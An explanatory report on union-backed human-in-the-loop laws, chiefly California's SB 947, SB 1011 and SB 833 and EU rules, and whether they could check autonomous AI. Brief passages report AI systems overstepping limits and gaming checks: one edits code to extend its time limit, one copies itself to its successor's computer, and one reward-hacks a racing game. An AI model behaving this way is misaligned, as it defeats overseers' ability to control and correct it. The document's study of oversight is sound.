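# Union-backed human-in-the-loop rules as a brake on autonomous AI

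## What human-in-the-loop rules are and what they might prevent

A human-in-the-loop rule is a law or contract clause that bars an automated system from acting, or its output from taking effect, without a person's involvement. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, traces a surge of such rules in American legislatures since 2025, mostly for healthcare, education, the public sector, journalism, critical infrastructure and criminal justice. Many of the bills did not come directly from unions, but unions see them as a vital protection, and broad coalitions of professional associations, consumer groups and civil society organisations often support them. Before this surge, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) had already pointed out in *Humans in the Loop* that legal rules affect, often badly, whether people stay in automated decisions or drop out of them.

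Unions want the rules to protect people at work. It is unclear whether the rules also help people keep control of advanced AI, or only protect particular jobs while the companies that build the most capable models continue as before.

If software that scores warehouse staff proposes dismissing a picker, a human-in-the-loop rule might require a manager to review the case and confirm the dismissal before it takes effect. That manager has one file to read and one decision to make. The people supervising AI at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are responsible for far more actions than any of them could read. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level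 instruction while people supervise. About 30,000 agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, were doing research and engineering there. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude also writes 80% of the company's production code, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

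### In, on and out of the loop

The meaning of "in the loop" is slippery, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a useful test, which is roughly what happens if the person does nothing. If the process then produces no effective decision, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the decision comes out anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. The warehouse manager is a gate, but changing one setting, so that the dismissal letter goes out after two days unless the manager objects, would make the same manager a switch. Baum and Laux's own example of a person on the loop is an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when something looks wrong.

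Humans are out of the loop when nobody can intervene before a system's action takes effect. Automatic emergency braking is an example, because it happens too fast for the driver to correct. Baum and Laux add that somebody may still be able to adjust the brake's sensitivity beforehand and revise it later, which they count as on-the-loop control exercised in advance.

Some rules combine the positions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* reported in 2025 that a Massachusetts bill backed by the Teamsters, a union with many drivers among its members, would require autonomous vehicles to carry a human safety operator who can intervene during the ride. By Baum and Laux's test, that operator is a gate for the trip, because it may not lawfully start without one, but only a switch for the driving. People commonly call both roles "human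 in the loop".

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of every decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Watching only for exceptions is faster, but it relies on attention that fades. Baum and Laux go further and argue that a person who must click "approve" on every case without exercising real judgment is not an overseer at all. By their account, an attentive person on the loop may protect people better than a bored person in the loop.

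### Where the systems are, and what could go wrong

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers. A familiar example is an app that assigns delivery jobs and cuts off couriers with low ratings. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) describes how such tools have spread from the platform economy into ordinary employment. FAIR Act NJ, a union campaign for a New Jersey bill, lists hiring, monitoring and evaluation among their current uses.

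All of that is deployment, which means putting an AI system to use in the world, such as triage software in a hospital. Frontier development, such as a training run for the next Claude, is the training, testing and internal use of the most capable models by the companies that build them. Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, belongs to both categories because the model is already in use and often helps build the next one. Things can go wrong at this stage before any customer sees a product. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

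The larger fear is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it more broadly as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that copied itself to rented servers and kept running after its developer tried to switch it off would immediately meet the Code's definition. It would also meet the Safety Report's if nobody could regain control of it. Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is, with some considering it implausible and others taking human extinction seriously as a possible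 outcome.

People could also lose control of AI gradually. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how AI systems could gain economic, cultural and governmental influence until people are no longer in control, even if no single system escapes.

### Four kinds of provision

Khan sorts the American bills into four groups, according to what they ask of the person and the machine.

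Simple human review is the least demanding requirement. A 2025 Virginia law bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without some human involvement. Kentucky's public-sector law of the same year makes review depend on the level of risk or how the AI is used. Weaker bills only require a company to report whether a human reviewer took part and to what extent. Under some of them, any human review of a document, for instance in healthcare, removes the duty to disclose that AI was used, so a quick glance is enough to avoid disclosure.

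Worker-in-command provisions give workers power over a machine's output, often through a right to "reject, modify, and override" it. The federal Right to Override Act, a 2025 bill, would let healthcare workers set aside the output of clinical software when, in their professional judgment, it conflicts with the patient's interest. A California bill on critical infrastructure would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier draft of that bill also barred system designs and performance metrics that might pressure workers to accept the model's recommendations. Another California bill would shield healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm.

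A third group of rules gives human evaluation more weight by requiring the reviewer to do independent work. Khan's leading example is California's SB 947, which covers firing and discipline. A Washington bill would apply the same idea to schools, barring them from disciplining a student based on an algorithmic prediction or score unless a person investigates and considers the context.

Protected-task provisions list work that software may not do. An Illinois nursing bill covers nursing assessments, care plans, and decisions on triage, admission, discharge and transfer. A 2025 Texas law prohibits using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits.

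These groups overlap and are not steps on a single scale. Protecting a task keeps the software out, so the worker has no machine output to check. Worker-in-command provisions are written for workplaces where the software will be used, and are meant to keep the worker in charge of it. Judging whether they work requires quite different evidence for each.

### Why unions want them, and why others might

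The most obvious reason for these rules is to protect jobs. Tom Mari, president of a Massachusetts Teamsters local, accused the robotaxi company Waymo of seeking trillions of dollars by eliminating jobs. Supporters usually cite safety as well. Paul Feeney, the state senator who introduced the safety-operator bill, said he wanted rules to "keep people safe and employed".

Professional judgment is a concern even where nobody loses a job. Supporters of worker-in-command bills argue that front-line workers have instincts that go beyond the data a system takes in. Khan adds that software that replaces workers' judgment can erode their skill and decision-making authority, and eventually their pay. Dignity is another concern. The package of laws that the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) celebrated in September includes SB 947 and bans on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and on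 tools that infer workers' emotional states. The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, said the laws would help "ensure human control over this technology, limit surveillance, and put workers first".

Gonzalez was talking about bosses and workplaces, but people who worry about losing control of AI also use the phrase "human control", and they have their own reasons to look at these laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for its loss-of-control scenarios: systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. Workplace law does not directly affect the first two, but it might affect the third. The report divides the environment into criticality (how important the connected systems are), access (the channels through which the AI can act) and permissions (what it may do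 without asking). A rule that a person must approve an action is, in effect, a legal limit on permissions, and a rule for the control room of a power grid applies that limit where criticality is high.

Legal rules might also keep limits on AI in place when companies' good intentions fail. The Safety Report expects competition to push companies towards weaker limits when safeguards are expensive or slow, and it lists critical infrastructure and AI research among the sensitive settings. The argument that the rules could prevent a gradual loss of control is looser but intuitive. If workers still make decisions and know how to make them, society has people who can take the work back from AI.

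### The brake claim and the oversight claim

Two claims often appear together in this debate. The brake claim is that human-in-the-loop rules slow the spread or development of autonomous AI. The oversight claim is that they give people a real ability to detect and stop harmful AI behaviour. Either claim can be true of a particular rule without the other being true.

The Massachusetts bill would effectively forbid driverless rides by requiring companies to hire safety operators. This would hold back robotaxis in the state even if the operators never watched the road. By contrast, the operator at the warehouse dashboard, given a clear display and a working stop button, may prevent a serious accident while barely slowing the robots' work. Some arrangements do little to either slow a system or check its outputs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, cites military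 officers who spent as little as twenty seconds approving the outputs of AI targeting systems, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic.

Human-in-the-loop rules might slow the deployment of autonomous AI without slowing its development. Fewer driverless taxis in Boston means slower deployment, but the effect on training new models depends on how much the developers rely on that market and whether they can sell elsewhere.

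Opponents of the rules often accept some version of the claim that the rules act as a brake, and object to them for that reason. Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a tech industry group, argued that the union campaign to limit AI-driven productivity would slow wage and economic growth. This is a prediction and, like the unions' hopes, is not evidence that a rule has slowed anything.

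### Four tests for a rule

Researchers have drawn up several lists of what a human overseer needs, and the lists largely agree. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that evaluates AI agents, and arrived at knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it, and timely intervention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks for usable evidence, time, authority and a means of changing the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds the overseer's willingness to act and whether an intervention is available in the situation at all. But these lists begin with a person who already has the job. A legal rule must first create that job in the right place, so coverage has to come before the rest:

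- Does the rule cover the activity?
- Does the person have authority to refuse, change or stop it?
- Can the person judge the output?
- Is there time to act?

The brake claim depends mostly on coverage. The oversight claim needs all four.

What a human-in-the-loop rule covers depends on its wording and on where the process begins and ends. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change but chooses its route on its own. A rule about lane changes would not affect how the car chooses its route, and a regulator who asked only whether the car had a human in the loop would be told yes, which would be misleading.

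Formal authority to override a system can have little effect if workers are penalized for using it. A nurse may have the right to override a recommendation but hesitate if each override lowers a performance score. The earlier draft of the California infrastructure bill addressed this problem. Workers can also be held responsible for outcomes they have no power to change. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a worker who absorbs the blame for a failure that somebody else shaped a "moral crumple zone".

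Judging the output is hard, even for willing experts. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and auditing the answer would have meant reading 7,230 words. In a biology laboratory, an agent meant to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies used one fly's speed for the whole group. Its figures fell within the accepted range by chance, so a reviewer who looked only at the result would have passed it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to the difficulty. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) therefore recommends that rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, and that workers regularly practise without it, as pilots do without autopilot.

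An hour of real review gives a manager a chance to catch a mistake, but it also delays the decision by an hour. How much time is enough depends on how quickly the harm becomes permanent. A manager who discovers a wrongful dismissal a week late can still reinstate the worker, but discovering a mistaken transfer late doesn't help if nobody can recall the money. When actions happen too fast to review, people have to rely on limits set beforehand, which can also fail. When Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research, some experiments exceeded the researchers' time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster.

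## Legal texts on human review of firing and discipline

California has the first state law in the United States to require human oversight when employers use software to fire or discipline people. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the package that included it as first-in-the-nation worker protections. The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters co-sponsored the bill, a year after Newsom vetoed an earlier version, SB 7. Both bills went through many drafts, which show what the unions asked for as well as what they got.

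The signed law is weaker than many descriptions of it. Khan used SB 947 as the leading example of a rule that makes the reviewer do independent work, which was true of the drafts until late August 2026. The final text lets the reviewer rely on the same data as the software. Some later summaries are wrong about this. In late October, the consultancy Employment Practices Solutions told employers in *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) that the reviewer must use information from outside the system.

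### How SB 947 works

The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), defines automated decision systems broadly. It covers any system that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that helps or replaces human judgment and materially affects people. It excludes spam filters, firewalls, calculators and databases. The definition clearly covers a program that ranks call-centre staff by predicted performance, but probably not a spreadsheet of last week's call times, although the spreadsheet could lead a manager to the same decision.

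What the employer must do then depends on how much it relied on the system:

- It may not rely *solely* on the system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
- If it relies *primarily* on the system, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision.
- If it relies on the system less than that, it has no duty to corroborate the decision or to notify the employee.

The law does not define "primarily". A manager who fires someone after seeing a low score and watching them work for an afternoon could plausibly call the score secondary. Employers therefore have a reason to describe their software as one input among several, regardless of how they used it.

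Corroboration can draw on the data the system collected or used, or on other relevant information such as personnel files, work products, peer reviews and witness interviews. Because either source is enough, an employer can meet the requirement without looking at anything the software hadn't already processed. The law sets no minimum time for the check and requires no training for the person who does it, who could be the manager who wanted the dismissal.

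If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to make the decision. This is the strongest part of the law because it gives the reviewer's disagreement a consequence. The employer can still dismiss the same employee on other grounds.

An employee learns about the system's role and the human review only when the decision arrives. At that point, an employer that primarily relied on a system must give the employee a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must disclose that reliance, confirm that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and name somebody the employee can contact. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used.

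The law helps employees who reach a hearing. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Employers hold the logs and know how they decided, so it makes sense to put the burden on them. But an employee must first find out that the employer used a system, and an employer that believes it did not rely primarily on the system sends no notice.

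The burden-of-proof clause also seems to contain a drafting error. It applies once somebody shows that a system was used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although lawmakers had removed deactivation (cutting off a gig worker's account) from the rest of the law. That phrase omits dismissal, which appears later in the same sentence. A court would probably read the clause as covering dismissals, but an employer's lawyer could argue otherwise.

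*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says that the state's labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can act on violations, but employees cannot sue under the law themselves. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. A company that unlawfully dismissed 200 people would owe $100,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, a small sum for a large employer. Other remedies could cost more. The commissioner or a prosecutor who brings a civil action can seek an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees, and CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) lists reinstatement among the possible remedies.

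It is unclear how many cases the state could handle. When lawmakers were considering SB 7, the commissioner's office expected to spend at least $603,000 in the first year and $570,000 in each later year, and warned that it would need more money to handle "more than a few dozen" complaints annually, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses in *SB 7* (2025). The same analysis says that nearly 17 million Californians work for wages or salaries, so a few dozen complaints is probably a low estimate.

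### What the unions lost on the way

Assembly amendments in 2025 narrowed SB 7 before it reached Newsom. They removed workers' rights to appeal a decision, to correct errors in their data and to sue. They also removed a ban on using software to predict workers' behaviour, and exempted the vendors that supply the systems.

The version of the California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025) that Newsom received still required much more disclosure than SB 947 does. Employers would have had to notify affected workers at least 30 days before introducing a system, keep an up-to-date list of every system in use, and tell job applicants if software would help decide whether to hire them. The bill covered independent contractors as well as employees. It required the human reviewer to read the software's output and to compile and review any other relevant information.

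Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his veto message at length in *SB 947* (2026). Newsom objected to notices for "even the most innocuous tools" and to overly broad restrictions. As an example of the second problem, he said that a ban on using customer ratings as the main input to a system could stop employers from rewarding good staff. He did not criticise the requirement for a human reviewer in the message.

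McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 947. The new bill did not require advance notice, but it brought back the right to sue and the ban on predicting behaviour, and it required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation. Business groups complained that it undid many of the amendments to SB 7. Over the following months, lawmakers removed most of what McNerney had restored, as shown by comparing the drafts with the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026).

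In April, senators narrowed the requirement for notice after a decision from cases where software assisted to cases where the employer primarily relied on it. On 16 June, McNerney's own amendments dropped the right to sue, the limit on customer ratings and a limit on using individual workers' data to set their pay. The largest cuts came on 21 August, ten days before the final vote, when the Assembly removed the provisions on contractors, deactivation and independent investigation, along with the general ban on prediction.

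| | SB 7 as vetoed (2025) | SB 947 in early June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Notice before use | 30 days, plus a list of systems | None | None |
| Reviewer's task | Review the output and any other relevant information | Investigate independently | Corroborate, possibly with the same data |
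| Uncorroborated output | No specific ban | Employer may not use it | Employer may not use it |
| Predicting behaviour | General ban already removed | Banned for employment decisions | General ban removed |
| Workers can sue | No | Yes | No |
| Civil penalty | $500 flat | $500 per violation | $500 per violation |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | No special rule | On the employer, once use of a system is shown |

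Compared with SB 7, the signed law gives the unions a better penalty, a ban on uncorroborated outputs and a more helpful burden of proof. These gains mostly help workers after a dismissal, while the unions' losses made it harder for workers to know about a system beforehand or to get an independent check of its output.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's publicity reflects the change. In May, his office promised "human oversight and independent verification" in *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). In its August release, the office dropped the word "independent" and promised "human oversight and verification".

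The loss of the independent investigation made some errors harder to catch. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to rate how safely people drove. The system wrongly penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who watched the footage would probably spot the mistake, even though the footage is the system's own data, but one who read only the log of "unsafe" events would confirm it. Reviewing the system's own data can therefore show that software has misread good data, if the reviewer checks the raw material, but is much less likely to reveal data that was wrong or incomplete from the start, such as a record from a broken scanner. An independent investigation could have caught both kinds of error.

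Removing contractors from SB 947 was a clearer loss. App couriers, who can lose their work when an account is closed, are among the people most exposed to automated dismissal, and the bill no longer helps them unless they are legally employees. Uber and Lyft registered as opponents of the bill and had an obvious interest in the change, but this doesn't show that they caused it.

The prediction rules were weakened in two steps. Until August, drafts banned employers from predicting workers' behaviour, beliefs or intentions in order to make employment decisions. They also included a narrower ban on using a system to "predict or take adverse action against" workers for exercising their legal rights. In early July, the Assembly changed "or" to "and" in the narrower ban. The committee had described a product called Perceptryx, which uses employee surveys and personnel data to produce a "Union Vulnerability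 Index" that flags groups or locations where staff might organise. Under the earlier wording, the prediction alone could have broken the rule. Under the signed wording, an employer appears to break it only by also acting against workers, although the law separately forbids using software to violate other labour laws.

### The union waiver and the defence exemption

SB 947 doesn't apply to people covered by a collective agreement that explicitly waives the law, sets out pay and working conditions, and provides "protection from algorithmic management". The law sets no minimum for that protection. A strong union could agree to waive the statutory process in return for more than the law offers, such as an independent investigation before every dismissal. A weak union might accept a vague promise of fairness in exchange for a pay rise. Only workplaces with a union can use the law as a bargaining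 chip in this way.

The law also exempts an employer's use of a system when that use is required by, or reasonably necessary to comply with, a federal statute, regulation or binding contract. The federal requirement must concern the development of aircraft for the national airspace, or of products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. The exemption applies only to the operations that the requirement covers, so a defence contractor cannot use it to dismiss cafeteria staff by algorithm.

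The drafting became stricter on this point. SB 7 and the early drafts of SB 947 allowed employers to comply with any federal regulatory or contractual requirement when supplying the federal government. The Assembly committee pointed out in June that this could cover a wide range of work unrelated to national security, and McNerney agreed to narrow it.

### European rules and the New Jersey bill

European law had a rule on automated decisions long before California did. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as losing a job. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when national or EU law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the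 contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The word "solely" weakens Article 22 too. If a manager signs off on a dismissal, the employer can claim that the decision wasn't solely automated, and the article has no separate rules for decisions that rest *primarily* on software. European regulators and judges have narrowed this gap. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that token human involvement isn't enough and that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Courts have also begun to apply Article 22 to automated dismissals.

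The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes much further, but only for people who work through digital labour platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. Article 10 requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, however heavily the platform relied on software. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their systems, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so.

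SB 947 has no equivalent protection for reviewers. It bans retaliation against employees who use their rights under the law, complain, or help enforce it. A personnel officer who refused to corroborate a dismissal and then lost a promotion might argue that the refusal helped enforce the law, but the text doesn't mention reviewers. The Directive is clearly better on authority to refuse, one of the four tests for a rule.

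Under Article 11, a worker can get an explanation of any decision that a system took or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person who has the necessary competence and authority. If the platform suspends or closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day this takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation.

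The Directive doesn't require the reviewer to find new evidence, so it shares one of SB 947's main weaknesses. A reviewer who approves a hundred suspensions in one morning has still formally made each decision. The rules on staffing and training make such quick approvals harder to defend, but how much harder will depend on national law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into their own law, which will determine who inspects platforms and what the penalties are.

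California's SB 947 and the Directive protect largely different groups. SB 947 covers employees in nearly every industry but not independent contractors. The Directive's rules on automated systems cover platform workers, whether employed or self-employed, but not ordinary employees in a bank or a hospital, who have to rely on the GDPR and national employment law.

New Jersey's FAIR Act is still a pending bill, so it is evidence only of what unions want. SB 947 has a large gap on hiring, which campaigners list among the uses of software. It gives applicants rejected by software no human review and no notice.

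### A warehouse worker with a low rate

Suppose a warehouse in California expects its staff to pick 100 items an hour. Software compares each worker's scans with that target and flags one picker, who averaged 80 over two weeks, for dismissal. A conveyor kept jamming during three of the picker's shifts, but the software has no data on conveyors.

The flag is a classification that helps an employer decide what to do about a person, so the software is an automated decision system. If it sends a dismissal letter without anyone looking at the case, the employer has broken the law by relying solely on the system. If a manager dismisses the picker mainly because of the flag, the employer must have a person corroborate the decision.

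That person might open the scan records, see that the average really was 80, and confirm the dismissal, which would probably satisfy the wording of SB 947. A more careful reviewer might look at individual scan times and notice long gaps on three afternoons. If everybody on the line had the same gaps, the records alone would suggest an equipment fault. But the law doesn't require the reviewer to look that closely, check the maintenance log or ask the picker what happened. The drafts that called for an independent investigation would have made the quick check much harder to justify.

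If the reviewer discovers the jams and concludes that the flag is misleading, the employer can't use it. Otherwise the picker receives a notice with the dismissal and can request a description of the data, which might mention scans per hour and the two-week average. The picker, who remembers the jams, could then complain to the labor commissioner, and the employer would have to show that it followed the rules. The review of the scan records might be enough to show this.

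An older California law could help the picker more. It requires employers to give new hires a written description of any quota, and it bars them from punishing anyone for missing a quota that was not disclosed or that leaves no time for meal breaks, rest breaks or using the bathroom. If the picker's rate had fallen because of bathroom breaks rather than a conveyor, the picker could use this law to challenge the quota itself, and corroboration under SB 947 would not make the quota lawful.

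If the same warehouse were in the EU and the picker were an ordinary employee of the warehouse company, the Directive would not apply. GDPR Article 22 might apply if no person played a meaningful part in the decision, and national law on unfair dismissal probably would apply.

If the picker instead gets shifts through a digital labour platform, and the platform's software proposes closing the account, the Directive applies in full. A person must make the decision. The picker gets written reasons no later than the day the account closes, can give a contact person the missing information about the jams, and can demand a review, with an answer within two weeks. SB 947 also requires the employer to name a contact, but only to provide information, and that person does not have to reconsider the decision.

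SB 947 would give none of these rights to a platform picker in California who is legally an independent contractor. The bill's drafts before 21 August would have given that worker an independent investigation before deactivation.

### Effects on employers and AI companies

SB 947 was not meant to stop employers from using software. McNerney told the Assembly committee that it "does not prohibit ADS [automated decision systems] in the workplace". The supporting coalition of unions and advocacy groups said the same and added that the bill allowed tools that make workplaces more efficient.

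The requirement could still slow some employers down. The coalition cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé website, in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, such as raises and layoffs. Of those, 20%, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. Managers who let software decide dismissals would have to involve a person. Most of the others would only have to check existing records and send a form letter.

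Opponents expected a much larger effect. In June, a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce warned of heavy compliance costs, expensive litigation and a "chilling effect on technology", but it was responding to a draft that still required an independent investigation. The clearest public cost estimate is for SB 7, which was also a more demanding bill. The Assembly Appropriations Committee calculated that if ten state bodies each needed two extra employees to comply, at about $150,000 per employee, the total would be $3 million a year. This was an illustration, not a forecast, because the committee did not know how many agencies used such systems. No employer has yet had to comply with SB 947, so there is no record of whether it slows anything.

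SB 947 applies to companies that develop AI only when they act as employers. If a Californian lab used a model to rank its engineers and dismissed the lowest-ranked one mainly on that basis, it would have to corroborate the decision and send the notice. The law would not require anyone to review or approve the lab's decision to start a training run, give thousands of agents access to its code or release a more capable model, because none of these actions disciplines or dismisses an employee. Other bills, such as California's SB 1011 on utilities, cover who may overrule a machine during the work itself.

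Early drafts of SB 7 applied some of their bans to vendors as well as employers, which was the closest either bill came to regulating software makers. Those bans might have affected an AI company that sold a tool for rating staff, but they would not have affected its research. The Assembly removed the vendor provision in 2025, before the bill reached Newsom.

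## Legal texts and contracts that require a human operator or decision-maker

In April 2026, California's legislature was considering SB 1011, a bill that described in unusual detail what people need to overrule AI in electricity and gas utilities. Such software might recommend which power line to switch off or which gas leak to repair first. By the end of May, lawmakers had removed most of the detail and the bill had stalled.

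State Senator Jerry McNerney, who also wrote SB 947, introduced SB 1011 in February. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes it as a second attempt, after the Assembly held up his broader bill on critical infrastructure, SB 833. *SB 1011* (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026) lists six union sponsors: the California Federation of Labor Unions, the California School Employees Association, a local of engineers and scientists, and three locals of the Utility Workers Union of America.

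### SB 1011 and the power grid

The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026) describes a very strict first version of the bill. That version required a person to review and approve every output of a high-risk system, and the reviewer had to be a licensed engineer if the output amounted to an engineering decision. It barred high-risk systems from carrying out actions or updating records by themselves. Utilities had to test new systems for 18 months before relying on them and give unions 180 days' notice of any system that would significantly change people's jobs.

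The committee pointed out that the bill also covered many older automated systems that don't use AI. An automatic recloser cuts the power when it senses a fault on a line, and restores it if the fault was temporary. Automatic valves can shut off gas during an earthquake. These devices are useful because they act without human approval, so requiring it for each output might have stopped utilities from using them. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems at public utilities. If that was right, the first version would have severely restricted safety equipment as well as autonomous AI.

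McNerney agreed to a rewrite that covered AI models instead. It required the California Public Utilities Commission to adopt standards by January 2028. Private utilities would file compliance plans, and the commission would make sure that the affected unions were consulted on them. The commission could also ban a model that made service less safe, affordable or reliable.

Under the April draft, described in California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011* (2026), the standards had to ensure four things about the people reviewing AI:

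- They have relevant expertise in the area of operations that the model affects.
- They have enough information, time and access to data to evaluate its output.
- They can reject, change or defer what it proposes without suffering for it.
- No workflow, performance target or operational pressure makes rejection "functionally impractical".

These criteria cover authority, judgment and time, three of the four tests for a rule. The last criterion is the most unusual. Suppose a control-room operator gets 60 recommendations an hour and can accept one with a click but must fill out a two-page form to reject it. The operator has full authority to refuse but will rarely use it. The April draft would probably have ruled out that design, but it might still have allowed a milder nudge, such as a weekly chart of how often each operator agreed with the model.

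The draft also required utilities to keep enough reviewers to prevent human review from becoming a formality. This would have helped oversight, because a reviewer can carefully check only so many outputs in a shift. It would also have protected union jobs.

The California Federation of Labor Unions warned that small errors in maps, records or control recommendations could lead to disasters such as undetected wildfires or gas leaks. It also feared that utilities would displace the engineers and field workers whose expertise keeps the system safe. The federation said utilities were using AI to shorten document searches, so its main worry was that AI would later spread to core operations.

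Business groups and utilities still opposed the rewritten bill. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill's definition of an AI model was so broad that it probably covered decades-old control systems. Other opponents doubted that the commission was equipped to regulate AI.

On 18 May, amendments deleted all four criteria, including the "unimpeded authority" that Khan highlighted. The amended text, as published by the legislation tracker GovBuddy (*SB 1011*, 2026), left the commission to set requirements for human review of high-risk or safety-sensitive uses. Utilities still had to employ enough people for "meaningful" review, but the commission would decide how many were enough. The commission could have restored the four criteria in its standards, but the bill did not require it to.

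Ten days later, McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file. It had passed three committees comfortably but never reached a vote of the full Senate. The two-year legislative session has since ended, so McNerney would need to introduce a new bill.

### SB 833 and state-run infrastructure

SB 833 covered state agencies that run or oversee critical infrastructure, such as highways, dams and water systems. McNerney sponsored the bill himself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) lists two supporters, Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai, and neither is a union.

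The committee's analysis explicitly connects a human-in-the-loop rule to loss of control. One of its examples is an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles and crashing into other boats, which scored more points than winning the race. In another example, a model that was due to be replaced copied itself to the computer meant for its successor. This bill had the clearest link to loss of control, but the unions behind SB 1011 did not sponsor it. Their arguments for SB 1011 had been about errors and lost jobs.

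SB 833 became more flexible as it moved through the legislature. Its first draft, included in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *SB 833*, declared an intent to ban AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure. Later drafts allowed AI but required a person to monitor it in real time and approve each plan or action before execution. They also exempted existing systems that a pause would destabilise.

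In July 2025, lawmakers replaced that exemption with a wider one. If an agency's own oversight staff decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive", the agency could review the system's actions periodically instead. California's transport department, for example, has tested AI that adjusts traffic signals as conditions change. Approving every signal change in advance would be impractical, so the department would almost certainly have used the exemption. A person would still have had to monitor the system, but as what Baum and Laux call a switch rather than a gate.

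That is reasonable for traffic lights. But the more actions a system takes, and the faster it acts, the easier it is to argue that approval would be disruptive, so the approval requirement would have been weakest for the most autonomous systems.

The bill required annual training for oversight staff and an annual assessment of risks, including risks of mass casualties. It did not protect an employee who refused to approve an action. It might also have missed some systems, because agencies would have had to recognise that it applied to their software. When the state's Department of Technology surveyed agencies about "high-risk" automated decision systems, a different category from the one in SB 833, all 198 that replied reported having none. The committee found this hard to reconcile with the agencies' visible use of AI.

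The Senate passed an earlier version of SB 833 by 37 votes to 0. According to GovBuddy's *SB 833* (2026), the Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, so it never reached Governor Newsom.

### Vehicles, trains and ports

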